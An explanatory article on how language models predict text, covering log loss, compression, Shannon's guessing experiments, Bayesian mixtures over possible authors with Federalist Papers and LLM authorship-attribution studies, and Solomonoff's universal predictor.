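# Predicting text by weighing its possible authors, and why the ideal predictor cannot be built

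## What a language model predicts and how its predictions are scored

A language model is a computer program that reads text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT by training a language model on trillions of words and then training it further to behave as an assistant. Predicting text partly involves working out where it came from. A reader who sees that a loose page is from a cookery book can guess a good deal about the next line, and a reader who recognises the cook can guess more. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to a predictor that considers every source a computer could imitate. Stating the idea exactly requires a few tools from probability and information theory.

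### Tokens and next-word distributions

Language models work on tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word from a fixed list. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens. The list for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 entries. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that this model's tokens averaged 4.79 characters on English web pages. Common English words are mostly single tokens, which is why people say "word" where the strict term is "token".

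The model's output is a next-word distribution, which gives each token on the list a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The example is simplified, because these four probabilities already add up to 1, while a real model gives every token at least a small probability. To write text, the software draws a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model, and the later training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training.

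Next-word distributions also settle the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, it is the product of the probabilities of the words, each taken given the words before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of the same book, works through an example with a simple model that predicts each word from only the word before it, using counts of neighbouring word pairs in 9,332 queries to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. For the query "I want English food", the product is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, where the last factor is the chance that the query stops after "food". Replacing "English" with "Chinese" gives about 0.00019, six times as much.

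### Log loss

Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came. The unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a word that the model was certain of costs nothing. The restaurant query comes to 15 bits, and a single word accounts for nearly two thirds of them:

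| Word | Probability | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| English | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| food | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (end of query) | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Whole query | 0.000031 | 15.0 |

If a model gives a word probability zero and that word occurs, the model's total loss in bits is infinite, however well it predicts the words that follow. Builders of word-counting models therefore shift a little probability from the word sequences in their training text to sequences that never occurred there.

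The score uses a logarithm because a simpler penalty, such as 1 minus the probability given to the word that appears, can reward exaggeration. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" three times in four and "coffee" the rest of the time. Under the simpler penalty, a forecaster who gives "tea" its true probability of 0.75 has an average penalty of 0.375, while one who gives it 1 averages only 0.25. Under log loss, the forecast of 0.75 has the lowest average penalty, at 0.811 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.944 bits for 0.9. A forecast of 1 receives an infinite penalty the first time "coffee" appears.

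Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating their true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this requirement, in 1956, and cites I. J. Good's 1952 work for the logarithmic score. Other scores are also strictly proper, including the squared error that Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950. The choice matters because two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Log loss suits text because the total over a document depends only on the probability the model assigned to that document, so the model with the lowest loss is the one that made the text most probable.

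The average of 0.811 bits in the example is what remains when the forecast is perfect. It is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how unpredictable the next word really is. The forecaster who said 0.9 paid 0.133 bits more than that, and the extra has a name too, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL divergence. For true probabilities p and stated probabilities q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

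with the sum running over all possible next words w. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. A model's average log loss is thus the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text's true distribution to the model's. Better training can only shrink the second part. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, unfortunately, so a log loss on real text does not come with a label saying how much of it was avoidable.

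### Prediction as compression

Log loss is also the length of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding, the method that connects the two, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece belonging to the actual first word, divides that piece among the possible second words, and so on. At the end of the restaurant query, the remaining piece is 0.000031 wide. The coder identifies this piece by writing down a number inside it, which takes about 15 binary digits, one for each bit of log loss. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and use the number to recover the words.

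According to *Lossless Compression* (2025), practical coders typically waste less than 2 bits on an entire sequence, however long it is, so the length of the code closely matches the log loss. KL divergence is then the number of extra bits per word that a sender sends by using the wrong probabilities. As *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out, training a model to reduce log loss also trains it to compress.

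Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, calculated how far 80 base models could compress 7,000 samples of text published around July 2026, recent enough that it was unlikely to be in the models' training data. They reported compressed size as a percentage of the original file size, because loss per token depends on how each model's tokenizer splits the text. Gemma-4-31B, a model with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), reduced news articles to 7.46% of their size, English fiction to 9.17% and C++ code to 3.16%. A character of plain English normally takes 8 bits, so these rates come to roughly 0.60 bits per character for news and 0.73 for fiction. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models compressed better, with the rate for fiction falling from 12.52% at 0.8 billion parameters to 10.15% at 9 billion. These figures are a sound measure of prediction, but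 they leave out the size of the model itself. The receiver also needs the model, which is far larger than all the test documents together, so the method is not a practical way to save disk space.

### Shannon's guessing experiment

People measured how predictable English is long before computers could predict it well. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reported experiments that used a human reader as the model. The reader guessed each character of an unfamiliar passage in turn before seeing it, choosing from 26 letters and a space. In one run of 129 characters, the reader guessed 89 correctly, with most errors at the beginnings of words and syllables.

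In a second version of the experiment, the subject kept guessing each letter until they got it right. Writing down the number of guesses for each letter turned the passage into a row of numbers. Of 102 letters, the subject guessed 79 on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight. Shannon saw that the numbers hold the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use them to recover the letters. The twin plays the same role as the receiver's copy of the model in arithmetic coding.

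To estimate the entropy of English, Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen letters each from one book, Dumas Malone's *Jefferson the Virginian*, and ran a similar test in which the subject already knew 100 letters. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. Shannon then calculated limits on the entropy from the share of letters found at each guess. The upper limit is the entropy of the guess numbers themselves, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of letters found at guess i. The lower limit is reached when the letters still possible at each point are all equally likely. With 100 letters known, the limits were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter. Without any knowledge of English, the entropy would be log₂ 27, or 4.76 bits per letter, so the constraints of the language remove about three quarters of the uncertainty.

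Shannon acknowledged that these figures are rough. He had few samples, and his proof of the lower limit assumes an ideal guesser, although a rough calculation persuaded him that the limit held for human guessers too. He remarked that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry usually gave poorer scores than ordinary literary prose.

Later repetitions have produced results close to his upper figure, partly because of how the data were analyzed. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) ran the experiment with 184 volunteers on sentences from Ukrainian news and obtained an upper limit of 1.20 bits per character, against 1.22 in a large 2019 study of English by Ren and colleagues. Lavreniuk and colleagues reached 1.20 by discarding the worst 65% of sessions, reasoning that bored volunteers make a language look harder to predict than it is. With every session that passed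 their check for cheating and lucky guessing, the figure was 1.83. The best language models scored about 0.7 on the same sentences. Lavreniuk and colleagues reasonably suspect that these models fit news too closely to represent Ukrainian as a whole. For this kind of news writing, the score still suggests that the entropy is at most about 0.7, because a model's average log loss on fresh text cannot fall below the entropy of that text, except by luck in the sample.

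Models can also use more of the preceding text than Shannon's subject did. Scheibner and colleagues measured log loss on web text and found values inside Shannon's limits at 100 characters of context. The loss kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, so text from much earlier was still helping to predict the next character. They consider two explanations. Characters thousands of places apart may depend on each other directly, as when a name returns. Or the whole text may share a hidden property, which a predictor can identify more precisely as it gets more text. In the second case, the text would have to be very predictable once the property is known, at less than half a bit per character. Their measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

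### Bayes' rule and the possible authors of a text

The hidden property could be the identity of the text's author, meaning any process that could have produced the text, treated as a probability distribution over texts. In this wide sense, Jane Austen is an author, and so are the weather bulletin as a type of document, a program that prints the digits of pi, and the restaurant model. Jurafsky and Martin also trained simple models on Shakespeare and on the *Wall Street Journal* and generated random sentences from each. The two sets of samples had no sentences and hardly any short phrases in common, which is enough to make the models different authors.

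Bayes' rule tells a reader how to revise an opinion about the author as the text comes in. In words, the probability of an author after the text is proportional to its probability before the text, multiplied by the probability which that author gives to the text. For an author a and a text x,

P(a | x) = P(a) × P(x | a) / P(x)

P(a) is the prior weight, the probability of the author before we read any of the text. P(x | a) is the likelihood, the probability that the author assigns to the text seen, which we calculate with the chain rule. P(a | x) is the posterior weight. The divisor P(x) is the sum of prior weight times likelihood over all the authors on the list. Dividing by it makes the posterior weights add to 1.

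Log loss makes the rule easy to apply, because each bit by which one author's loss is lower than another's doubles its relative weight. The restaurant model has a loss of 15 bits on "I want English food". Suppose that a newspaper model has a loss of 18 bits and that the two start with equal prior weight. The three-bit difference gives the restaurant model 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the weight of the newspaper model, or 8/9 against 1/9. If the newspaper model had started with eight times the weight, the two would have ended with equal weight.

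MacKay and Bauman Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, applied the rule to language. Their candidates were all the possible tables of word-pair probabilities, and in principle they predicted the next word by averaging the tables' predictions according to posterior weight. On a corpus of two million words, the method, with some approximation, did about as well as the standard technique of the day and needed less computing. However, every table based its predictions on only the previous word, while most things that write text take more of the preceding words into account.

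Can a program predict text well by weighing who might have written it? How long can the list of possible authors get before nobody can carry out the calculation?

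## Predicting the next word from a short list of possible authors

A program can predict text by weighing its possible authors if it is given a list of them, a prior weight for each, and a way to calculate the probability that each would write any given text. The list can be short. A famous case from American history had two candidates, and three invented writers are enough to show the arithmetic.

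### The procedure

1. List the possible authors.
2. Give each author a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Multiply each prior weight by the author's likelihood for the text so far.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products. The results are the posterior weights.
5. For each possible next word, multiply every author's probability for that word by the author's posterior weight, and add up the results. This gives the mixture prediction.
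6. When the next word appears, multiply each author's weight by the probability that the author gave to that word, divide by the new total, and go back to step 5.

Suppose a page opens with instructions for heating a liquid. It could come from a recipe writer, a chemist or a satirist who parodies instructions of all kinds. Recipes are common, so the recipe writer gets a prior weight of 0.6, the chemist 0.3 and the satirist 0.1.

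| | Recipe writer | Chemist | Satirist | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Likelihood of the opening | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | |
| Prior weight × likelihood | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Posterior weight | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Probability of "stir" next | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Probability of "titrate" next | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.049 |
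| Posterior weight after "titrate" | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.016 | 1 |

The recipe writer started with twice the chemist's weight, but the opening is twice as probable under the chemist, so the two now have equal weights of 0.48. The mixture prediction for "stir" is then 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Now suppose the next word is "titrate", a laboratory term for measuring a solution's concentration by adding another solution bit by bit. The chemist's weight rises to 0.98, because the word is a thousand times as probable under the chemist as under the recipe writer. If the three authors still gave "stir" the same probabilities as before, the mixture prediction for it would now be 0.199, almost the chemist's 0.2.

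A simpler program might pick one leading author and copy that author's predictions. Here the opening leaves a tie, and a program that broke it in favour of the recipe writer would give "titrate" a probability of 0.0001 and lose 13.3 bits. The mixture loses only 4.4 bits because it averages the authors' predictions while it is still unclear who is writing.

Real openings have far smaller probabilities than these, so in practice a program compares the authors' log losses instead.

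### Deriving the mixture formula

The averaging in step 5 follows from Bayes' rule. Write x for the text so far and w for a possible next word. The probability of w given x is the probability of the longer text divided by the probability of the shorter one:

P(w | x) = P(xw) / P(x)

As in Bayes' rule, P(x) is the sum of prior weight times likelihood over all the authors, and P(xw) is the same sum for the longer text. By the chain rule, an author's likelihood for the longer text is P(x | a) × P(w | x, a). Therefore

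P(w | x) = Σₐ P(a) P(x | a) P(w | x, a) / P(x) = Σₐ P(a | x) P(w | x, a)

The last step is Bayes' rule. Under the rules of probability, anyone who accepts the list and the prior weights must also accept this prediction. The same algebra shows that updating the weights one word at a time gives the same answer as recomputing them from the whole text.

If the author is drawn at random according to the prior weights, no predictor that sees only the text can have a lower expected log loss, because log loss is a strictly proper score. In practice the prior weights are often guesses, so it helps to know how much a bad guess can increase the loss.

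### How much the mixture can lose

The mixture's probability for a whole text is a sum of terms, one for each author, and none of the terms is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as any single term:

P(x) ≥ P(a) P(x | a)

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about log loss:

−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x | a) + log₂ (1 / P(a))

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the author's. So the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of any author on the list by more than log₂ (1/prior weight) bits. For the whole text, the limit is 0.74 bits for the recipe writer, 1.74 for the chemist and 3.32 for the satirist. In a thousand-word text by the chemist, 1.74 bits is less than 0.002 bits per word.

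Bayes' rule also gives the exact difference between the mixture's total loss and an author's at any point, which is log₂(the author's posterior weight / the author's prior weight). After "titrate", the chemist's total loss is 11.29 bits and the mixture's is 13.00. The difference of 1.71 bits is log₂(0.983/0.3), and it can rise only to 1.74 as the chemist's weight approaches 1. The mixture's total loss is more than 9 bits lower than the recipe writer's.

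The proof holds for every possible text, including random typing, whether or not anyone on the list wrote it. But predicting almost as well as the best author on the list is of little use if all of them predict badly.

Lengthening the list adds few bits to the predictor's maximum loss. With equal prior weights, the predictor falls at most 10 bits behind any author on a list of a thousand, and at most 20 bits behind any author on a list of a million. No method can guarantee a smaller gap. If N authors each always write one fixed text, all of them different, a predictor has a total probability of 1 to divide among the N texts. At least one text therefore gets 1/N or less, and on that text the predictor falls at least log₂ N bits behind the author who was certain of it. The upper limit for each author depends only on that author's prior weight, so it also holds for an infinite list.

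### The disputed Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymous essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison later gave different authors for twelve of the essays. The two men's styles are hard to tell apart by eye. Their undisputed essays average 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence.

Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, treated the question as a choice between two authors, Hamilton and Madison. They multiplied the initial odds by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one author wrote the essay divided by its probability if the other did. For evidence they counted common words such as "by", "to" and "upon", because the frequency of a word like "war" depends on the essay's subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand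 words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

Calculating a likelihood requires a probability for each possible count of a word, which can come from the Poisson law for rare events. Under this law, a word that appears λ times on average in a paper of a given length has probability λᵏe^(−λ)/k! of appearing k times. In an example with simplified rates, Mosteller and Wallace supposed that a 2,000-word paper would contain "also" 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it and once if Madison did. Four occurrences then have probability 0.00158 under Hamilton and 0.0153 under Madison, a ratio of about 10 to 1 in favour of Madison. A historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1.

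A single word is weak evidence, but the ratios multiply if the words are independent. Mosteller and Wallace used 30 words and estimated each man's rates from 94,000 words of Hamilton and 114,000 of Madison. The evidence favored Madison for all twelve disputed papers. After corrections for several approximations, the odds were 80 to 1 for No. 55, the weakest case, and 800 to 1 for No. 56. The evidence for the other ten was stronger.

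The form of the likelihood mattered far more than the prior assumptions about word rates. The Poisson distribution assumes that an author's rate for a word stays fixed from one essay to the next. The negative binomial distribution lets the rate vary, so a burst of one word counts for less. For No. 51, switching from the negative binomial to the Poisson multiplied the odds for Madison by about 100,000. Both versions pointed to Madison, but the exact size of such odds deserves little trust.

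With the negative binomial, the method also identified the right author for all 98 papers and extracts of known authorship. The test was lenient because the word rates came from the same texts.

Newer studies mostly reach the same conclusion. Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, also favoured Madison when they trained a classifier on counts of function words, the grammatical words that hold sentences together. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) is a partial exception. It clustered the essays by their function words and placed Nos. 55 and 62 with 43 essays known to be Hamilton's. The doubt about No. 55 is unsurprising, but Mosteller and Wallace had found strong evidence that Madison wrote No. 62. The clustering method grouped essays only by similarity and did not use the signed work to learn each man's habits, so its result is weaker evidence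 about a choice between two known authors.

### Likelihoods from a language model

Counting words ignores their order. A language model gives a probability to the whole text, and so it can supply the likelihood directly.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small language model from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. Each model's training data was about 643,000 tokens of one novelist's writing, with one book held out. They then measured every model's log loss on the held-out books. In all ten repetitions, which used different books and samples, each held-out book had its lowest loss under its own author's model. The method also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson, as most scholars now do, although it was first published as the work of L. Frank Baum.

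Training a model for each author takes a lot of computation when the list is long. *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution* (Hu, Zheng and Huang, 2024) uses one general model for all candidates. For each candidate, the model receives a known text by that person, followed by the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:" and then the unknown text. The probability the model gives the unknown text is the candidate's likelihood, and all candidates have equal prior weight.

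In one example with two film reviewers, the natural logarithms of the likelihoods were −958.41 and −964.51, a difference of 6.10, which gives odds of about 446 to 1 in favor of the first. Over 100 trials with ten randomly chosen reviewers and one sample from each, the method picked the right person 85% of the time using Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. With 50 reviewers, the figure was 76%. The method therefore ranks candidates well, but these results don't establish that odds of 446 to 1 are wrong only once in 447 cases.

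Without the linking sentence, accuracy fell to 70%. Hu and colleagues also asked a chat version of the same model to name the author. It was right 31% of the time, compared with 79% when they calculated likelihoods from the same chat version. The models date from 2024, so the 31% doesn't indicate how well a current chatbot would answer. But the gap shows that a model's probabilities can contain evidence about authorship that is missing from its answers.

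Some ways of using a language model lose that evidence. Jeong and Rockova also turned each Federalist essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text mostly by its meaning, and trained classifiers on those. On essays left out of training, the best language-model embedding gave a squared error of 0.12, while a compressed summary of function-word counts gave about 0.01 or less. They point out that embeddings place words with similar meanings close together. "Upon" and "on" mean nearly the same thing, yet the choice between them is some of the best evidence for telling Hamilton from Madison.

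### When the true author is missing from the list

Posterior weights add up to 1, so some author on the list must have the largest weight even if none of them wrote the text. Suppose a pharmacist wrote the page about heating a liquid, and after 100 words the chemist's total loss is 900 bits, the recipe writer's 950 and the satirist's 960. The chemist's weight is then almost exactly 1, but the chemist's loss of 9 bits per word may be far higher than usual for real chemistry. The weights only compare the listed authors with each other, so a program should also check whether the leading author predicts the text as well as expected.

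As a precaution, the list can include a general model of English as a catch-all author. If that model has a prior weight of 0.01, the mixture's loss over the whole text is never more than about 6.6 bits above the model's own. Shrinking the other prior weights by 1% to make room for it adds at most 0.015 bits to the mixture's loss.

In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder attribution becomes when the true author may not be on the list. To compare style rather than subject matter, they first had a language model rewrite the unknown text in a neutral style. A second model then scored how probable the original wording was, given the neutral version and a sample of the candidate's writing. On English fan fiction, the method was right 89% of the time when the author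 was always on the list. When the test included texts by outsiders and the method could answer "none of these" if the best score fell below a threshold, accuracy was 76%.

The same problem limits the odds in the Federalist study. Mosteller and Wallace warned that their model left out "outrageous events", such as Madison heavily revising Hamilton's drafts, or a blunder in the calculations. If such an event has one chance in a thousand and would produce much the same word counts, odds of millions to one that Madison simply wrote the paper cannot be right. They concluded that even thousands to one might be too extreme.

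They also found that the list might be missing an author. Hamilton and Madison had both worked on Nos. 18, 19 and 20, and the counts pointed strongly to Madison as the main writer of Nos. 18 and 19. No. 20 was less clear, because it was short and Madison's notes suggested that much of it came from the English essayist Sir William Temple. Since Temple is not on the list, the procedure counts his habits as evidence for whichever of the two Americans wrote more like him.

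### When the author changes partway through

The method also assumes that one author wrote the entire text, which is false for joint papers. The longer the first author writes, the more slowly the mixture adjusts to the second. After "titrate", the chemist has a thousand times the recipe writer's weight. If the chemist then copies out a recipe for marmalade, the recipe writer has to gain 10 bits before their weights are equal. A word like "stir", to which the recipe writer gives a probability of 0.5 and the chemist 0.2, adds 1.3 bits, so this takes eight such words. If the chemist had first written another hundred words, each favouring the chemist by one bit, it would take more than eighty.

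The usual fix is to let the author change. Before each word, the program could take 1% of every author's weight and divide it equally between the other two. The recipe writer's weight is then at least 0.5% at the start of every word, so catching up takes about six words, however long the chemistry went on. If the author never changes, this rule adds about 0.015 bits per word to the loss, or 15 bits over a thousand words. The bound on the mixture's loss still applies, because "the chemist for 200 words, then the recipe writer" is also an author in the wide sense, and the 1% rule spreads prior weight over all such combinations.

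Noticing a change of author in real text is difficult when the subject stays the same. Miralles-González and colleagues tested whether their method could tell if neighbouring paragraphs of Reddit posts had the same author. With a larger model, it scored 84% on the 2024 task in which differences in subject could help reveal a change of author, and 69% on the hardest task, which controlled for subject. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

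### When the text does not settle who wrote it

Even with a complete list and a single author, a predictor can't tell who wrote the text if it fits several authors equally well. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, studies this problem in a model with two sources and two symbols, 0 and 1. One source strictly alternates the symbols (0 1 0 1), and the other tosses a fair coin for each symbol. The active source can change from time to time, and the predictor sees only the symbols.

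Suppose that the sequence so far has alternated and that the predictor gives the alternating source a posterior weight π. The alternating source is certain that the next symbol will differ from the last one, and the coin gives this a probability of 1/2. By the mixture formula, the prediction is

π × 1 + (1 − π) × 1/2 = (1 + π)/2

With π = 0.9, the predictor gives alternation a probability of 0.95, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.29 bits. If the coin is producing the symbols, the true entropy is 1 bit, so the prediction is far too confident. Its average loss on the next symbol is 2.2 bits, more than twice the loss from a 50–50 guess. Little evidence is needed to reach a weight of about 0.9. If the sources started with equal weight and could not change, three alternations in a row would raise the weight to 8/9, and a fair coin alternates three times in a row once in every eight attempts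 on average.

Corielli calls the result "false authority" and proves that it affects even a perfect predictor with unlimited training data. The proof is correct, but it covers only cases where the more likely source is the wrong one. Across all the sequences that lead to a weight of 0.9, the alternating source is active nine times in ten, and a forecast of 0.95 comes true 95% of the time. Someone who could see the source would face no uncertainty in those nine cases and 1 bit in the tenth, an average of 0.1 bits. The predictor's uncertainty of 0.29 bits is therefore too high on average, but the predictor cannot tell from the text which case is the tenth.

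False authority is also compatible with the bound on total loss. In the version where the sources start with equal weight and cannot change, the mixture is 2.17 bits ahead of the coin after three alternations. If the next symbol repeats the last one, the mixture loses 4.17 bits on it and the coin loses 1. The mixture ends up exactly 1 bit behind, which is log₂ (1/0.5), the most the bound allows. A predictor can therefore have a low total loss and still make a large error on one word, which may be the word a reader cares about.

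Making the predictions less extreme does not solve the problem, because it adds no information about which source is active. Software that generates text often has a temperature setting, and values above 1 flatten the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the probability of alternation falls from 0.95 to 0.81. That is closer to the truth if the coin is active, but if the alternating source is active, it raises the rate of wrong symbols from 5% to 19%.

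Outside evidence can help. Corielli adds a signal that names the active source and is right with probability γ. If the signal names the coin, Bayes' rule changes the weight of the alternating source from π to

(1 − γ)π / [(1 − γ)π + γ(1 − π)]

This is below 1/2 only when γ is greater than π. A predictor with a weight of 0.9 on the wrong source will therefore change its favourite only if the signal is more than 90% reliable:

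| Reliability of the signal | Weight left on the alternating source | Probability of alternation | Entropy of the prediction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (useless) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The error in the entropy shrinks gradually as the signal becomes more reliable, with no jump at 0.9. A signal that is right 80% of the time corrects nearly half of the error, even though the alternating source is still the most probable. Only a perfect signal removes the error completely. For a language model, the signal might be a retrieved document, the output of a calculator or a note from a human reviewer. The calculation assumes that the predictor knows how reliable the signal is. A model that has never learned how reviewers' notes relate to the text that follows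 will gain nothing from one in its prompt.

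## Extending the list to every author a computer could run

A list of possible authors only helps if someone on it predicts the text well, so the safest list would leave nobody out. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that comes close, containing every process that a computer can imitate. Because the list is infinite, its authors can't all have the same prior weight, so Solomonoff gave more to those with shorter programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea to two old pieces of advice. Epicurus recommended keeping every theory that fits the observations, which Solomonoff's predictor does, and William of Ockham recommended the simplest, so the predictor gives simpler theories more weight.

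### Typing programs at random

A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would eventually type the works of Shakespeare, but any other text of the same length is just as likely. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, give the monkey a programmable computer instead. The monkey types a random program, and the text is whatever the program prints. Texts with a pattern are now much more likely than texts without one. On a two-key typewriter, the probability of typing a billion zeros is 2^(−1,000,000,000), but a program that prints them might be only a few hundred bits long, so the monkey is far more likely to type the program.

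The computer in Solomonoff's construction is a universal monotone machine. A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output in order, and can never erase what it has written. A universal one can imitate every other monotone machine. Its input begins with a description of the machine to imitate, followed by that machine's own input. The description must be self-delimiting so that the universal machine can detect where it ends.

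A coin toss decides each bit of the input. A particular program of ℓ bits therefore has probability 2^(−ℓ), and the probability that the output begins with the text x is a sum over programs:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which the machine finishes printing x. Otherwise it would count the same program again with every possible extra bit on the end. The prediction for the next symbol b is then a ratio:

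M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

A universal machine is too complicated to work through by hand, but we can do the arithmetic for a toy machine. Its first few input bits select one of four behaviours. Suppose the text so far is 0101.

| Input begins with | What the machine prints | Part of M(0101) | Part of M(01010) | Part of M(01011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a copy of the rest of its input | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
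| 10 | 010101… without end | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 110 | 000000… without end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0101 and then nothing | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.406 | 0.266 | 0.016 |

To print 0101 by copying, the machine needs the input 00101, which is five bits long and so has a probability of 1/32. The predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is 0.266/0.406, or 0.654, and the probability that it is 1 is 0.038. The other 0.308 is the probability that the text stops here. If we know the text continues, we can rescale the two predictions to 0.944 and 0.056.

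Real text only has to be turned into bits first. A list of 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token.

### The same predictor as a mixture

The toy machine's total is also a mixture over four authors. An input that begins with 0 makes the machine print random bits, so one author is a fair coin with a prior weight of 1/2. The coin gives 0101 a likelihood of 1/16, so it contributes 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 to the total, as shown in the table. The alternating author has a prior weight of 1/4 and gives 0101 a likelihood of 1.

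*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* applies the same regrouping to a universal machine. It groups together all the inputs that begin with a description of the same author. The author's prior weight is the probability of typing such a description by chance, and the author's likelihood is the probability that the remaining random bits then produce x. Adding up the products of weight and likelihood gives M(x). The authors on this list are called the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

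A semimeasure gives every text x a number ρ(x) between 0 and 1, with

ρ(x) ≥ ρ(x0) + ρ(x1)

For an ordinary probability distribution over endless texts, the two sides are equal and the empty text has probability 1. The inequality allows for programs that stop producing output, such as the toy machine's program 111.

A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if some program can produce a rising series of estimates that approaches ρ(x). M has this property because we can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−ℓ) to the estimate whenever a program of ℓ bits finishes printing x. The estimate never falls, but a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x later. We therefore cannot tell in general how close the estimate is, which is why the predictor is uncomputable.

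The mathematician Leonid Levin developed most of these definitions in a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin and in his 1971 thesis. Levin showed that the class has a largest member, up to a constant factor, and M is such a member. Solomonoff's original version did not require programs to be self-delimiting, and Chater and Vitányi note that this caused a good deal of mathematical trouble in early attempts.

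Many presentations choose the prior weights directly. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives author *a* the weight 2^(−K(*a*)), where K(*a*) is the author's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for that author. The random-typing weight is at least as large, because it adds up all the programs for an author, not just the shortest. The two choices can give different predictions, but the probability either predictor gives a text is always at least a fixed fraction of the other's. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, credit this result to *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011).

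### Dominance and convergence

Take any author a on the list. With probability 2^(−K(a)), the random input begins with the shortest program for a. The machine then behaves like a, so it prints x with probability P(x | a). This is only one of the ways in which the machine can print x, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(a)) × P(x | a)

This property is called dominance. In terms of log loss, it is the same bound as for short lists, with 2^(−K(a)) as author a's prior weight. The Solomonoff predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of any author a by at most K(a) bits.

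Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 follows from dominance. If a wrote the text, the predictor's excess loss over a, averaged over all the texts a might have written, is the KL divergence from a's distribution to M, which dominance limits to K(a). By the chain rule, this total is the sum of the expected divergences at each symbol. None of these divergences is negative, so for their sum to stay within K(a) however long the text runs, they must shrink towards zero. The predictions therefore approach the true probabilities, on average, even though the predictor is never told who the author is.

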